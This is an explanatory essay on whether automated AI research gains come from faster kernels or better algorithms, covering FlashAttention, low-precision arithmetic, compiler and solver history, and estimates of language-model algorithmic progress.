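# Kernel tuning and new algorithms as sources of speedup in automated AI research

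## What is the difference between a faster kernel and a better algorithm?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Much of it is done by coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code over many steps without a person directing each one. These agents can make an existing computation run faster on the chips a company already owns, or they can change the computation so that a model reaches the same ability with less arithmetic. The two kinds of improvement look the same on a monthly computing bill, but they have different limits, and a forecast of AI progress depends a good deal on which kind agents mostly deliver.

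Forecasters have new reasons to distinguish faster kernels from better algorithms. The AI company Anthropic now develops its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, AP (2026) reported from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures from OpenAI and found that its models' pretraining loss on a fixed sample of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. (Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text, and lower is better.) Bigger training runs, faster kernels, new methods or better data could each produce a decline like that, and each would support a different forecast.

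The difference matters most for a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this loop could set off runaway progress. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed, so all the improvement has to come from software. Faster kernels alone could not sustain it, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

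### Where the time goes in a training run

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters, until it predicts text well. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most of the chips used are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform thousands of operations at once. A program for a GPU consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one step, such as a matrix multiplication. A kernel loads its inputs from memory, computes the result, and writes it back.

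*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that models learn to write code partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kernels suit this kind of training because a script can check a kernel's output and measure how long it takes to run.

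Four quantities fix the length of a run:

training time = operations needed / (number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation)

A chip's peak rate is the most arithmetic it can do in a second, according to its maker. FLOP utilisation is the share of that peak a program achieves. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimate the compute used to train a published model by multiplying peak rate, utilisation and chip time. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a database of notable models, works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the run comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Large runs typically reach 30–50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or the network.

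In an example with round numbers, a model with 170 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run needs about 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 40% utilisation and finish in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table changes one part of this example at a time.

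| Change | Kind of gain | Term that changes | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29 |
| Better kernels | Systems | Utilisation rises from 40% to 50% | 23 |
| A number format the chip handles twice as fast | Systems | Usable peak rate doubles | 14.5 |
| A better learning-rate schedule | Tuning | Operations fall by 10% | 26 |
| A new architecture | New method | Operations fall by half | 14.5 |

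A systems gain means running the same computation in less time or at lower cost. It can come from kernels, number formats, parallelisation (dividing the work among chips) or the use of memory. A tuning gain comes from better settings for a known method, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A new method is a changed architecture, optimizer, objective or algorithm that needs fewer operations for the same result, or gets a better result from the same number. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only part of the network, which reduces the arithmetic per token.

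The gains multiply, so with the better kernels and the new architecture together, the run takes under 12 days. Instead of shortening the run, a company can use better algorithms to run more copies of a model, run them faster or make them more capable, as Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* points out.

The two rows at 14.5 days would be hard to tell apart from outside, but engineers have to redo much of the systems work when the chips change, while the halved operation count carries over to the next cluster. Starting from 40% utilisation, faster kernels can also give at most a 2.5-fold speedup. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how far better algorithms can reduce the operation count.

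### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain, because days saved on one cluster are a poor unit for comparison. The gain is the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to increase to match the new method's result. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to estimate it. Two models are trained with the same compute C, one using the old method and one adding the new technique, and their performance is measured. The next step is to estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C. For example, if the old method would need 5 × 10²⁵ operations to match what the new one does with 10²⁵, the gain is 5.

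The measured gain depends heavily on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, OpenAI's technique of training a model on human demonstrations and preferences, produced a gain above 3,900 for following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. Quoting only the larger number would badly overstate how much more capable the model had become.

The gain from a new method can also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old one at compute C. A gain is scale-invariant if f is the same for every C, and scale-dependent otherwise. The "Chinchilla" correction of 2022 is scale-dependent. Researchers at DeepMind found that developers should put relatively more of a growing budget into training text and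 less into model size. This changes settings, so it is a tuning gain. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), it was worth a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how scale dependence can inflate a company's own estimate of its algorithmic progress. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the company records a gain of a little over 3. If it had run the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 methods might have needed just 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5. The lower figure is the right input for a forecast in which chips stay fixed.

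Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the software. Systems gains increase training compute, because they let the same chips perform more operations in a month. In the example above, the better kernels raise the number of operations the cluster performs in 29 days from 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁵. The new architecture has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, which brings effective compute to 2.5 × 10²⁵. Counting the kernels again as "algorithmic progress" would give 3.1 × 10²⁵, overstating the total by a quarter.

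### Better data

Training on better text can also let a model reach a given ability with fewer operations, even if the training program is identical. The reduction appears in the identity's operations term, and better text has a compute-equivalent gain like any new method, but it is neither code nor an algorithm. Developers improve the text by filtering out bad material, paying experts to write good examples, or having a strong model generate examples for a weaker one.

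An essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter calls "algorithmic progress" probably a misnomer because most of the measured gains may come from data, though its author is not sure the numbers support this. One example is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities while using 3% of the training compute, a roughly thirtyfold reduction that doesn't count the compute needed to train BERT first.

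### FlashAttention: the same output with less memory traffic

Some real improvements are hard to classify as either a faster kernel or a better algorithm. The best known is FlashAttention (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which speeds up the attention step of a Transformer, the standard architecture of language models. In attention, the model compares every token with every other, so a text of 1,024 tokens gives a table of more than a million scores. An operation called softmax then turns each row of scores into weights that sum to one, by taking the exponential of every score and dividing each result by the row's total. The weights determine how much each token draws on the others.

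The standard program writes the whole table to the GPU's main memory, reads it back for the softmax, then writes out the weights and reads them back too, which leaves the arithmetic units idle most of the time. The experiments used an Nvidia A100, whose main memory holds 40–80 gigabytes and moves 1.5–2 terabytes a second. Its on-chip memory is about ten times faster, but each of the 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of it.

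FlashAttention never writes the table to main memory. The obstacle is that softmax needs a row's total before it can produce a single weight, and a full row may not fit on the chip. The method, called tiling, gets round this with two running numbers per row:

1. Load one block of keys and values (the vectors that tokens are compared against, and the vectors to be averaged) into on-chip memory.
2. Load a block of queries (the vectors of the tokens doing the comparing), along with their partial output, the largest score so far in each row, and the running sum of exponentials.
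3. Compute the scores for this pair of blocks on the chip.
4. Update the largest score. If it has risen, shrink the old sum and the old partial output to match, then add the new block's share.
5. Write back the partial output and the two running numbers, discard the scores, and go on to the next block.

Suppose a row has scores 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the chip handles two at a time. After the first pair, the largest score is 3. Subtracting it from each score and summing the exponentials gives e⁻² + 1 = 1.135. The second pair raises the largest score to 4, so the old sum shrinks by a factor of e to 0.418. The new pair adds 1.135, for a total of 1.553. Processing all four scores at once gives the same total, so the method is exact.

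*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, needs as much arithmetic as before. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, needs more, because FlashAttention recomputes scores it did not store. Dao and colleagues measured both passes together on a medium-sized GPT-2. Arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The GPU therefore performed 13% more operations, at about 6.5 times the earlier rate.

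FlashAttention is a systems gain. It sped up whole training runs less than it sped up the attention step, and the size of the gain depended on the baseline. GPT-2 trained 3 times faster than with common implementations, but BERT-large trained only 15% faster than the previous record, which was set with code that specialists had already optimised.

FlashAttention is also a better algorithm by any textbook definition. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can asymptotically beat its memory traffic across all sizes of on-chip memory. It made training on longer sequences practical, and they used it to train the first Transformer to do better than chance on Path-X, a test with sequences of 16,000 elements. A faster kernel can therefore make it practical to train a model with new abilities, a benefit that the accounting above would not include.

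### Low-precision arithmetic: new chips and a changed method

Computers can store a number in 32 bits, or in 16, 8 or fewer. Shorter numbers reduce memory traffic, and a chip with circuits for them has a higher peak rate. Older chips don't get this benefit. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that the 8-bit speedups of FlashAttention-3 are unavailable on chips of the A100's generation or earlier. Shorter numbers also mean coarser rounding, which can make the trained model worse. Engineers then have to change the training method until the loss of quality is tolerable. If the chip runs twice as fast but the run needs 10% more operations to reach the same result, the net speedup is about 1.8 times.

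Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company that buys chips supporting a shorter number format, adapts its learning algorithm and kernels to use it, and ends up with costs 1.3 times lower. The staff could fairly call that algorithmic progress, while an outsider would see only that the company had bought chips with more arithmetic per dollar. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, suspects that some industry estimates count such gains as both algorithmic progress and better hardware. This is plausible because Epoch AI's database counts an operation as one operation at any precision, so a switch to a shorter format already appears there as extra compute.

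It makes sense to count the speedup from shorter number formats as a systems gain, because they raise the usable peak rate, after subtracting the effect of any extra operations they require. Agents working with a fixed set of chips can get this speedup only to the extent that those chips already support the formats.

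## How much of computing's past speedup came from better algorithms?

Outside machine learning, researchers can separate the effects of software and hardware by running old and new programs on the same machine. In the fields they have studied most closely, better software has contributed about as much speedup as better chips on average, but the gains vary widely. Algorithms for nearly half of the standard problems in computer science have barely improved, while for some others a better algorithm did what no faster chip could have done. Rewriting code without changing the algorithm has also produced enormous speedups, though mostly for programs that were very slow to begin with.

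### A 60,000-fold speedup with the same arithmetic

In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) looked for future speedups in software, algorithms and chip design because transistors cannot get much smaller. In their best-known example, they made a matrix multiplication about 60,000 times faster by rewriting the code while keeping the schoolbook method, which takes about 2n³ additions and multiplications for two n × n matrices.

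FastCode's *mxm demo* (2024), a set of teaching slides, splits a similar exercise into smaller stages. The matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, so every version performs the same 137 billion operations.

| Version | Change | Seconds | Speedup over previous version | Share of chip's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain Python | 21,042 | – | 0.001% |
| 2 | Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| 3 | C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
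| 4 | Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| 5 | Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| 6 | Loops run in parallel | 3.04 | 18 | 5.4% |
| 7 | Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3 | 12.6% |
| 8 | Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23.5% |
| 9 | Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 41.7% |

The total speedup is about 53,000-fold. (The slides list a speedup of 1.38 for version 7, but the running times give 2.3.) Reordering the loops helps because the processor then reads neighbouring numbers from memory in sequence. Divide-and-conquer splits the matrices into blocks small enough for the processor's fast cache, much as FlashAttention does with its table of scores. A vector instruction applies one operation to several numbers at once.

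Today's coding agents should be able to complete all of these stages. Versions 2 to 5 need a translation, a swapped pair of loops and a compiler setting, and version 6 mostly requires marking which loops can run at the same time. Versions 7 and 9 require knowledge of the chip's cache and instruction set, but textbooks and open-source libraries contain worked solutions. Frontier training runs already reach 30–50% of peak performance, about the same as the last version in the table, so an agent would find little of this work left to do on them.

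Version 9 runs at 42% of peak, so further rewriting could make it at most 2.4 times faster. Intel's professionally engineered library was slightly slower, at 0.41 seconds. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts in its abstract that future gains from software, algorithms and chip design will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

Much of the 53,000-fold speedup comes from starting with Python. The same final code is 140 times faster than version 5, a sensible C program on one core. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) shows how much the baseline matters even within one language. NumPy, a library that calls expert-tuned code, multiplied two matrices about 3,000 times faster than standard Python, but only 48 times faster than PyPy, a version of Python that compiles programs as they run.

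### Forty-five years of compilers

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, are the longest-running attempt to automate this kind of tuning. In 1998 Todd Proebsting proposed, half-jokingly, that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, tested this on a standard set of benchmark programs. He compared how fast the programs ran without compiler optimisations to the best speed the manufacturer had reported with them.

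Compiler optimisation made programs that mostly handle whole numbers 3.3 times faster on average, and scientific programs 8.1 times faster. Over the 45 years since research on optimising compilers began, those gains average 2.8% and 4.9% a year. Scott put the gain from hardware at 60% a year. The 3.3 figure is slightly too low, because the compiler he used for the whole-number programs still improved the code a little with optimisation off.

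An informal retest by a software developer, also titled *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compared two versions of the LLVM compiler released ten years apart. The newer version took about twice as long to compile a graphics library, and most of the resulting code ran 10–20% faster. The library's author had already tuned it by hand, which left less for a compiler to improve.

Agents can probably do better than these figures suggest, because they can also make changes that compilers have left to programmers. In the matrix example, the two compiler stages (versions 5 and 8) together gave a factor of 6, while the changes a person made, reordering the loops and splitting the matrices into blocks, gave a factor of 15.

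### Why problem size matters so much

A better algorithm reduces the number of operations, and the reduction usually grows with the size of the problem. For example, bubble sort sorts n items by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order, which takes on the order of n² operations in the worst case. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones, which takes on the order of n log n operations.

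For a thousand items, bubble sort needs about a million operations (n²) and merge sort about 10,000 (n log₂ n), a hundredth of the work. For a million items, the counts are a trillion and about 20 million, a factor of 50,000. At a billion operations a second, bubble sort would take 17 minutes and merge sort a fiftieth of a second. If a programmer tuned bubble sort to run 100 times faster, it would match merge sort at a thousand items but still be 500 times slower at a million. Some of the gains in language models depend on scale in a similar way.

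Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, carried out the broadest survey of gains from better algorithms. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 "families", each containing the algorithms for one problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case operation count as the input size n grows. They compared the yearly improvement of 110 families with that of processors on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

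| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family would have improved as fast as hardware only on problems of about a trillion items. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Some already had the best possible algorithm, while others may have attracted little research. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. These families typically went from an algorithm that took exponential time, which makes even moderately large problems impractical to solve, to one that took polynomial time, such as n³.

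Much of the calculated speedup in that last group comes from the baseline. The first algorithm in a family is often brute force, and nobody would have run an exponential algorithm on a million items, so the speedup is measured against a computation that never took place. The improvement was still real, because it made those problems solvable.

Operation counts could also mislead if the better algorithms carried large fixed costs. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed detailed step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and the gains hardly changed. Matrix multiplication is an important exception. Since 1990 mathematicians have found methods that beat the schoolbook count on paper, but the fixed costs are so large that the survey found no working implementations of them. (AI systems have since joined the search for better multiplication schemes.)

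The survey leaves out much of what makes AI more efficient, including parallel versions of algorithms, versions that only save memory, and methods that give approximate answers. FlashAttention would not qualify, since it performs more arithmetic than the standard program. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that gradient-based training is a heuristic with no guarantee of finding the best solution, so a better way to train a neural network would not qualify either. Sherry and Thompson suggest that algorithms have mattered especially in machine learning because its datasets are large. That is plausible, but it extrapolates from problems of a different kind.

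### Linear and integer programming

Companies use linear programming to plan things like shipping and production. It finds the best quantities, such as the cheapest amounts to send from each factory, when the costs and limits are all linear. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, for instance because a company cannot open half a warehouse. That makes the problem much harder, since a solver may have to search a huge tree of possibilities.

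Robert Bixby measured the early progress of CPLEX, a commercial solver. He concluded that better machines and better algorithms had each sped up the solving of linear programs by a factor of about a thousand, so a model that might have taken a year to solve ten years earlier took under 30 seconds. Bixby later ran Gurobi, which also sells a solver, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that his position gave him an incentive to show large gains.

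Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran solvers from about 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern desktop processor. They compared the fastest solver from each generation on each problem. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new software was about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones. They also ran the same old software on an old and a new computer, and estimated from this that hardware had become about 20 times faster.

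Hardware and software gains multiply, so the fairest way to divide the credit is to count doublings. Linear programming became 180 times faster, or 7.5 doublings, and software supplied 3.2 of them (42%). Mixed-integer programming became 1,000 times faster, or 10 doublings, and software supplied 5.6 (57%).

"Software" here includes a lot of systems work. Koch and colleagues say that the theory of linear programming made little progress in these years. The gain came from techniques such as simplifying problems before solving them, making better use of matrices that are mostly zeros, and dividing the work among cores. Mixed-integer solvers gained more from new methods that reduce the number of branches they must search.

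The 50-fold figure also leaves out the largest improvement. In a 2017 benchmark of 240 problems, no old solver could solve 149 of them within a day, even on the modern machine. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on these. Still faster chips would not have let the old solvers finish many of them, because only 14 problems took the old software between two hours and a day. The rest took it less than two hours or more than a day.

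Including the unsolved problems in the average makes the speedup depend on how failures are scored. The speedup is 37 if each failure counts as one hour, 335 if it counts as 24 hours, and 8,125 if a hundredfold penalty is also applied to the 24 hours.

The same difficulty affects longer comparisons. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, interpreted Bixby's measurements of successive CPLEX versions from 1991 to 2007 as a doubling of speed roughly every year, or a total speedup in the tens of thousands. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate of 780,000 for mixed-integer solvers from 1991 to 2015, excluding hardware. But when Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly, the average speedup was 68, according to Koch and colleagues. His tests had a limit of 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, within which the 1991 version solved only 15% of the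 problems. A problem that would have taken that version a year was counted as taking eight hours at most, so 68 is probably far too low.

Koch and colleagues expect new ideas to bring smaller gains, because they help fewer and fewer problems. They also found that no leading solver used GPUs in 2020. That has begun to change for linear programs, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* lists GPUs among sources of continuing progress.

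### Old solvers on new machines, and new solvers on old ones

Satisfiability (SAT) solvers are programs that test whether some choice of true and false values can meet a list of logical conditions. Engineers use them to check chip designs, among other things. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old solvers and three modern ones on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 server. Every solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

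| Average number of problems solved | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

On average, modern software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the modern machine. If a problem counts as solved when any of a combination's three solvers solved it, each combination solved 124 problems.

The bottom-right corner shows why the credit is hard to divide between hardware and software. A new machine alone adds 27 solved problems and new software adds 41, but the two together add 138, so about half of the improvement appears only when both change. Part of this may come from the choice of problems, since solving twice as many does not mean running twice as fast. But modern solvers also seem to depend on modern chips. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new machine and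 only 77 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for recent hardware.

The experiment also tested a new method more cleanly, using several generations of SAT solver that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in the same plain style, without hardware tricks. On the 2019 machine, his version of the older backtracking method solved 4 problems. His version of clause learning, in which the solver records the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it, solved 98. It solved 31 even on the 1999 machine, so the new method contributed more than two decades of hardware improvement did. The advantage shrinks when a preprocessing step simplifies the problems first. On the new machine, the older method then solves 45, and clause learning solves 104.

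### Sudden jumps and smooth averages

Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improved in large, infrequent jumps, while hardware improved smoothly. Their clearest example is the maximum subarray problem, which involves finding which stretch of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander's brute-force solution of 1977 took on the order of n³ operations for a list of n numbers. Within two years, better algorithms reduced that to n² and then n log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane reduced it to n.

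For a list of a million numbers, the successive improvements cut the work by factors of a million, 50,000 and 20, for a combined speedup of a trillion. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares this with a 30,000-fold gain from hardware over thirty years. Progress then stopped because any correct method has to read every number at least once. Gains from better algorithms can run out, just as gains from code tuning do, though for most problems nobody knows where the limit is.

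Grace, by contrast, found that progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. She looked at SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning, and found that algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. Chess programs, for instance, gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, about half of it from faster machines.

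Both findings can be true because algorithms for a single problem improve in jumps, but a solver or a chess program combines many techniques and researchers test it on many problems, so the jumps average out. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gives this as part of the reason commercial solvers have improved smoothly. Language models also combine many techniques, so a smooth trend in their efficiency would not rule out large individual discoveries.

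Grace warns that her figures are probably optimistic, because people write about algorithms that have improved. SAT solvers gained only 5–15% a year in competitions, where the organisers measured every entry, but much more in studies that picked their problems afterwards. The physics examples came from a report that seemed intended to win support for large simulations. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology also generalised from a famous success. It wrote in 2010 that in many areas algorithms had contributed far more than processor speed, but Sherry and Thompson point out that its evidence came only from linear solvers.

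Algorithms and hardware often contribute similar amounts, which may not be a coincidence. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas but need computing power to explore them, so faster machines lead to better algorithms. Sherry and Thompson's data fit this poorly, since discoveries became less frequent after the 1970s while chips kept improving. But their survey covers exact algorithms, which a mathematician can often find with pen and paper. Hanson's explanation is more convincing for solvers and neural networks, where people usually have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works.

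If Hanson is right, algorithms would improve more slowly with a fixed stock of chips than they did in the past. The solver studies measured progress on constant hardware, but the people who made that progress had faster machines to experiment on every year.

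## What has made language models cheaper to train?

By most estimates, the number of operations needed to train a language model to a given ability falls at least threefold every year. This is much faster than the improvement in mixed-integer solvers, which better software made 50 times faster over about twenty years. A stream of new algorithms may not be the cause. The most detailed breakdown of the gains up to 2023 attributes most of them to a single architecture, the Transformer, whose advantage grew as developers trained larger models. Other researchers attribute most of the gains to better training data. Both explanations mainly concern pretraining, while much of the improvement of the past two years has come from reinforcement learning.

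All of these estimates count operations, so they leave out faster kernels and other systems gains.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Most estimates rely on records of published models, because few researchers can afford to rerun old training methods at modern scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to data on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The formula relates a model's performance to its size, amount of training text and release date, and they measure progress by the effect of the date. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published a second estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which includes some gains from post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning.

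Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of a capability index, he identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fit a line to them. The slope shows how fast the required compute falls. This is "catch-up" progress because it measures how much compute developers need to match an existing capability.

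| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 2–50 (95%) |
| Scher for MIRI, median slope | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | – |
| Scher for MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 | – |
| Scher for MIRI, overall forecast | Catch-up, the following year | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
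| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

Scher chose the weights in the average of 60 by judgement. Lines like his are often fitted to only a handful of models, and a single pair can imply an absurd rate of progress. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

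The fitted formulas have a different weakness. Ho's 2024 model wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimated growth rate too high or too low, and Ho accepts that the true rate might be as low as a ninth of the published one.

Some of the agreement between estimates is also accidental. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply the compute requirement halves every six to eight months. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models to imitate large ones.

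A direct comparison gives some support to the lower end of the range. The open model gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of training compute. Epoch AI converts the difference into a gain of 2–5 times a year.

The difference between these rates grows as they compound. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency triples each year, the later model's methods should be about 700 times as efficient, and if it grows tenfold each year, about a million times. Ho finds the million-fold gain hard to believe because the two models don't look that different. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with newer forms of attention and position encoding, but it is still a Transformer.

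### Small changes, measured one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho's 2024 study. They started with ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. In an ablation, a researcher removes or replaces one component and measures how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss.

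| Change | Kind of gain | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the inputs of each layer instead of the outputs | New method | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | New method | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | New method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | New method | 1.17 |
| Choice among common learning-rate schedules | Tuning | under 1.05 |

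The combined gain is smaller than the separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare swapping one old part into a modern Transformer to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform much worse than it did in a Model T. Such a swap may therefore exaggerate how much the newer part contributed.

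This is a good reason to be careful with lists of improvements from automated research. Ten gains of 10% would multiply to a factor of 2.6, but an agent that measured each one separately could end up with a much smaller combined gain.

The largest change of the period was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. At this small scale, the modern Transformer, with all the changes included, was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Published estimates suggest at most a further factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts, 1.68 from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 3 from better data. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 80, which leaves a factor of 275 unexplained.

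### How one old change can look like steady progress

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by repeating the comparison at several sizes. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate for each family. For each architecture they fitted a curve to the lowest loss it could reach with compute C:

loss = 1.9 + a / C^α

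The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. Suppose the old architecture has exponent α and the new one a larger exponent β. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute-equivalent gain at compute C:

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are the same, the gain is a constant k, regardless of compute C. If the new architecture has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute without further changes to the algorithm.

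The Transformer had a larger exponent than the LSTM. Its advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold, near the 60-fold gain in Ho's 2024 study. The modern and retro Transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the changes made after 2017 look scale-invariant. The choice of optimizer also looks scale-invariant.

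The other scale-dependent gain came from Chinchilla's correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. OpenAI researchers derived the older rule in 2020 from small models. It worked well at that scale but became more wasteful as models grew.

Gundlach and colleagues reported a total gain of 6,930 in the version they presented at the ICML conference in 2026. They have since revised the figure to 3,360.

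| Source of gain at 2023 scale | First version | Revised version | Share of doublings (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 725 | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 6,930 | 3,360 | 100% |

The revised total accounts for 11.7 of the 14.4 doublings in the 22,000-fold gain. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from data, tokenizers, many small improvements or an error in the original estimate.

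The yearly rate of progress therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer, invents nothing more, and trains it with 4.2 times as much compute every year, about the historical rate for notable models. According to the first version of the paper, its algorithmic efficiency would rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the gain would stay at a factor of 2, so the growth rate would be zero. Merge sort's advantage over bubble sort similarly grows as lists get longer, even though neither algorithm changes.

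Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how much the estimated efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 depends on training compute. The first version of Gundlach's account gives a 21,400-fold gain if compute grows as it actually did, which implies that efficiency doubled every 7 months. If compute stays at 10¹⁸ operations throughout, the gain is 155-fold, which implies a doubling every 13 months. The revision would probably lower the larger figure, but a wide gap would remain.

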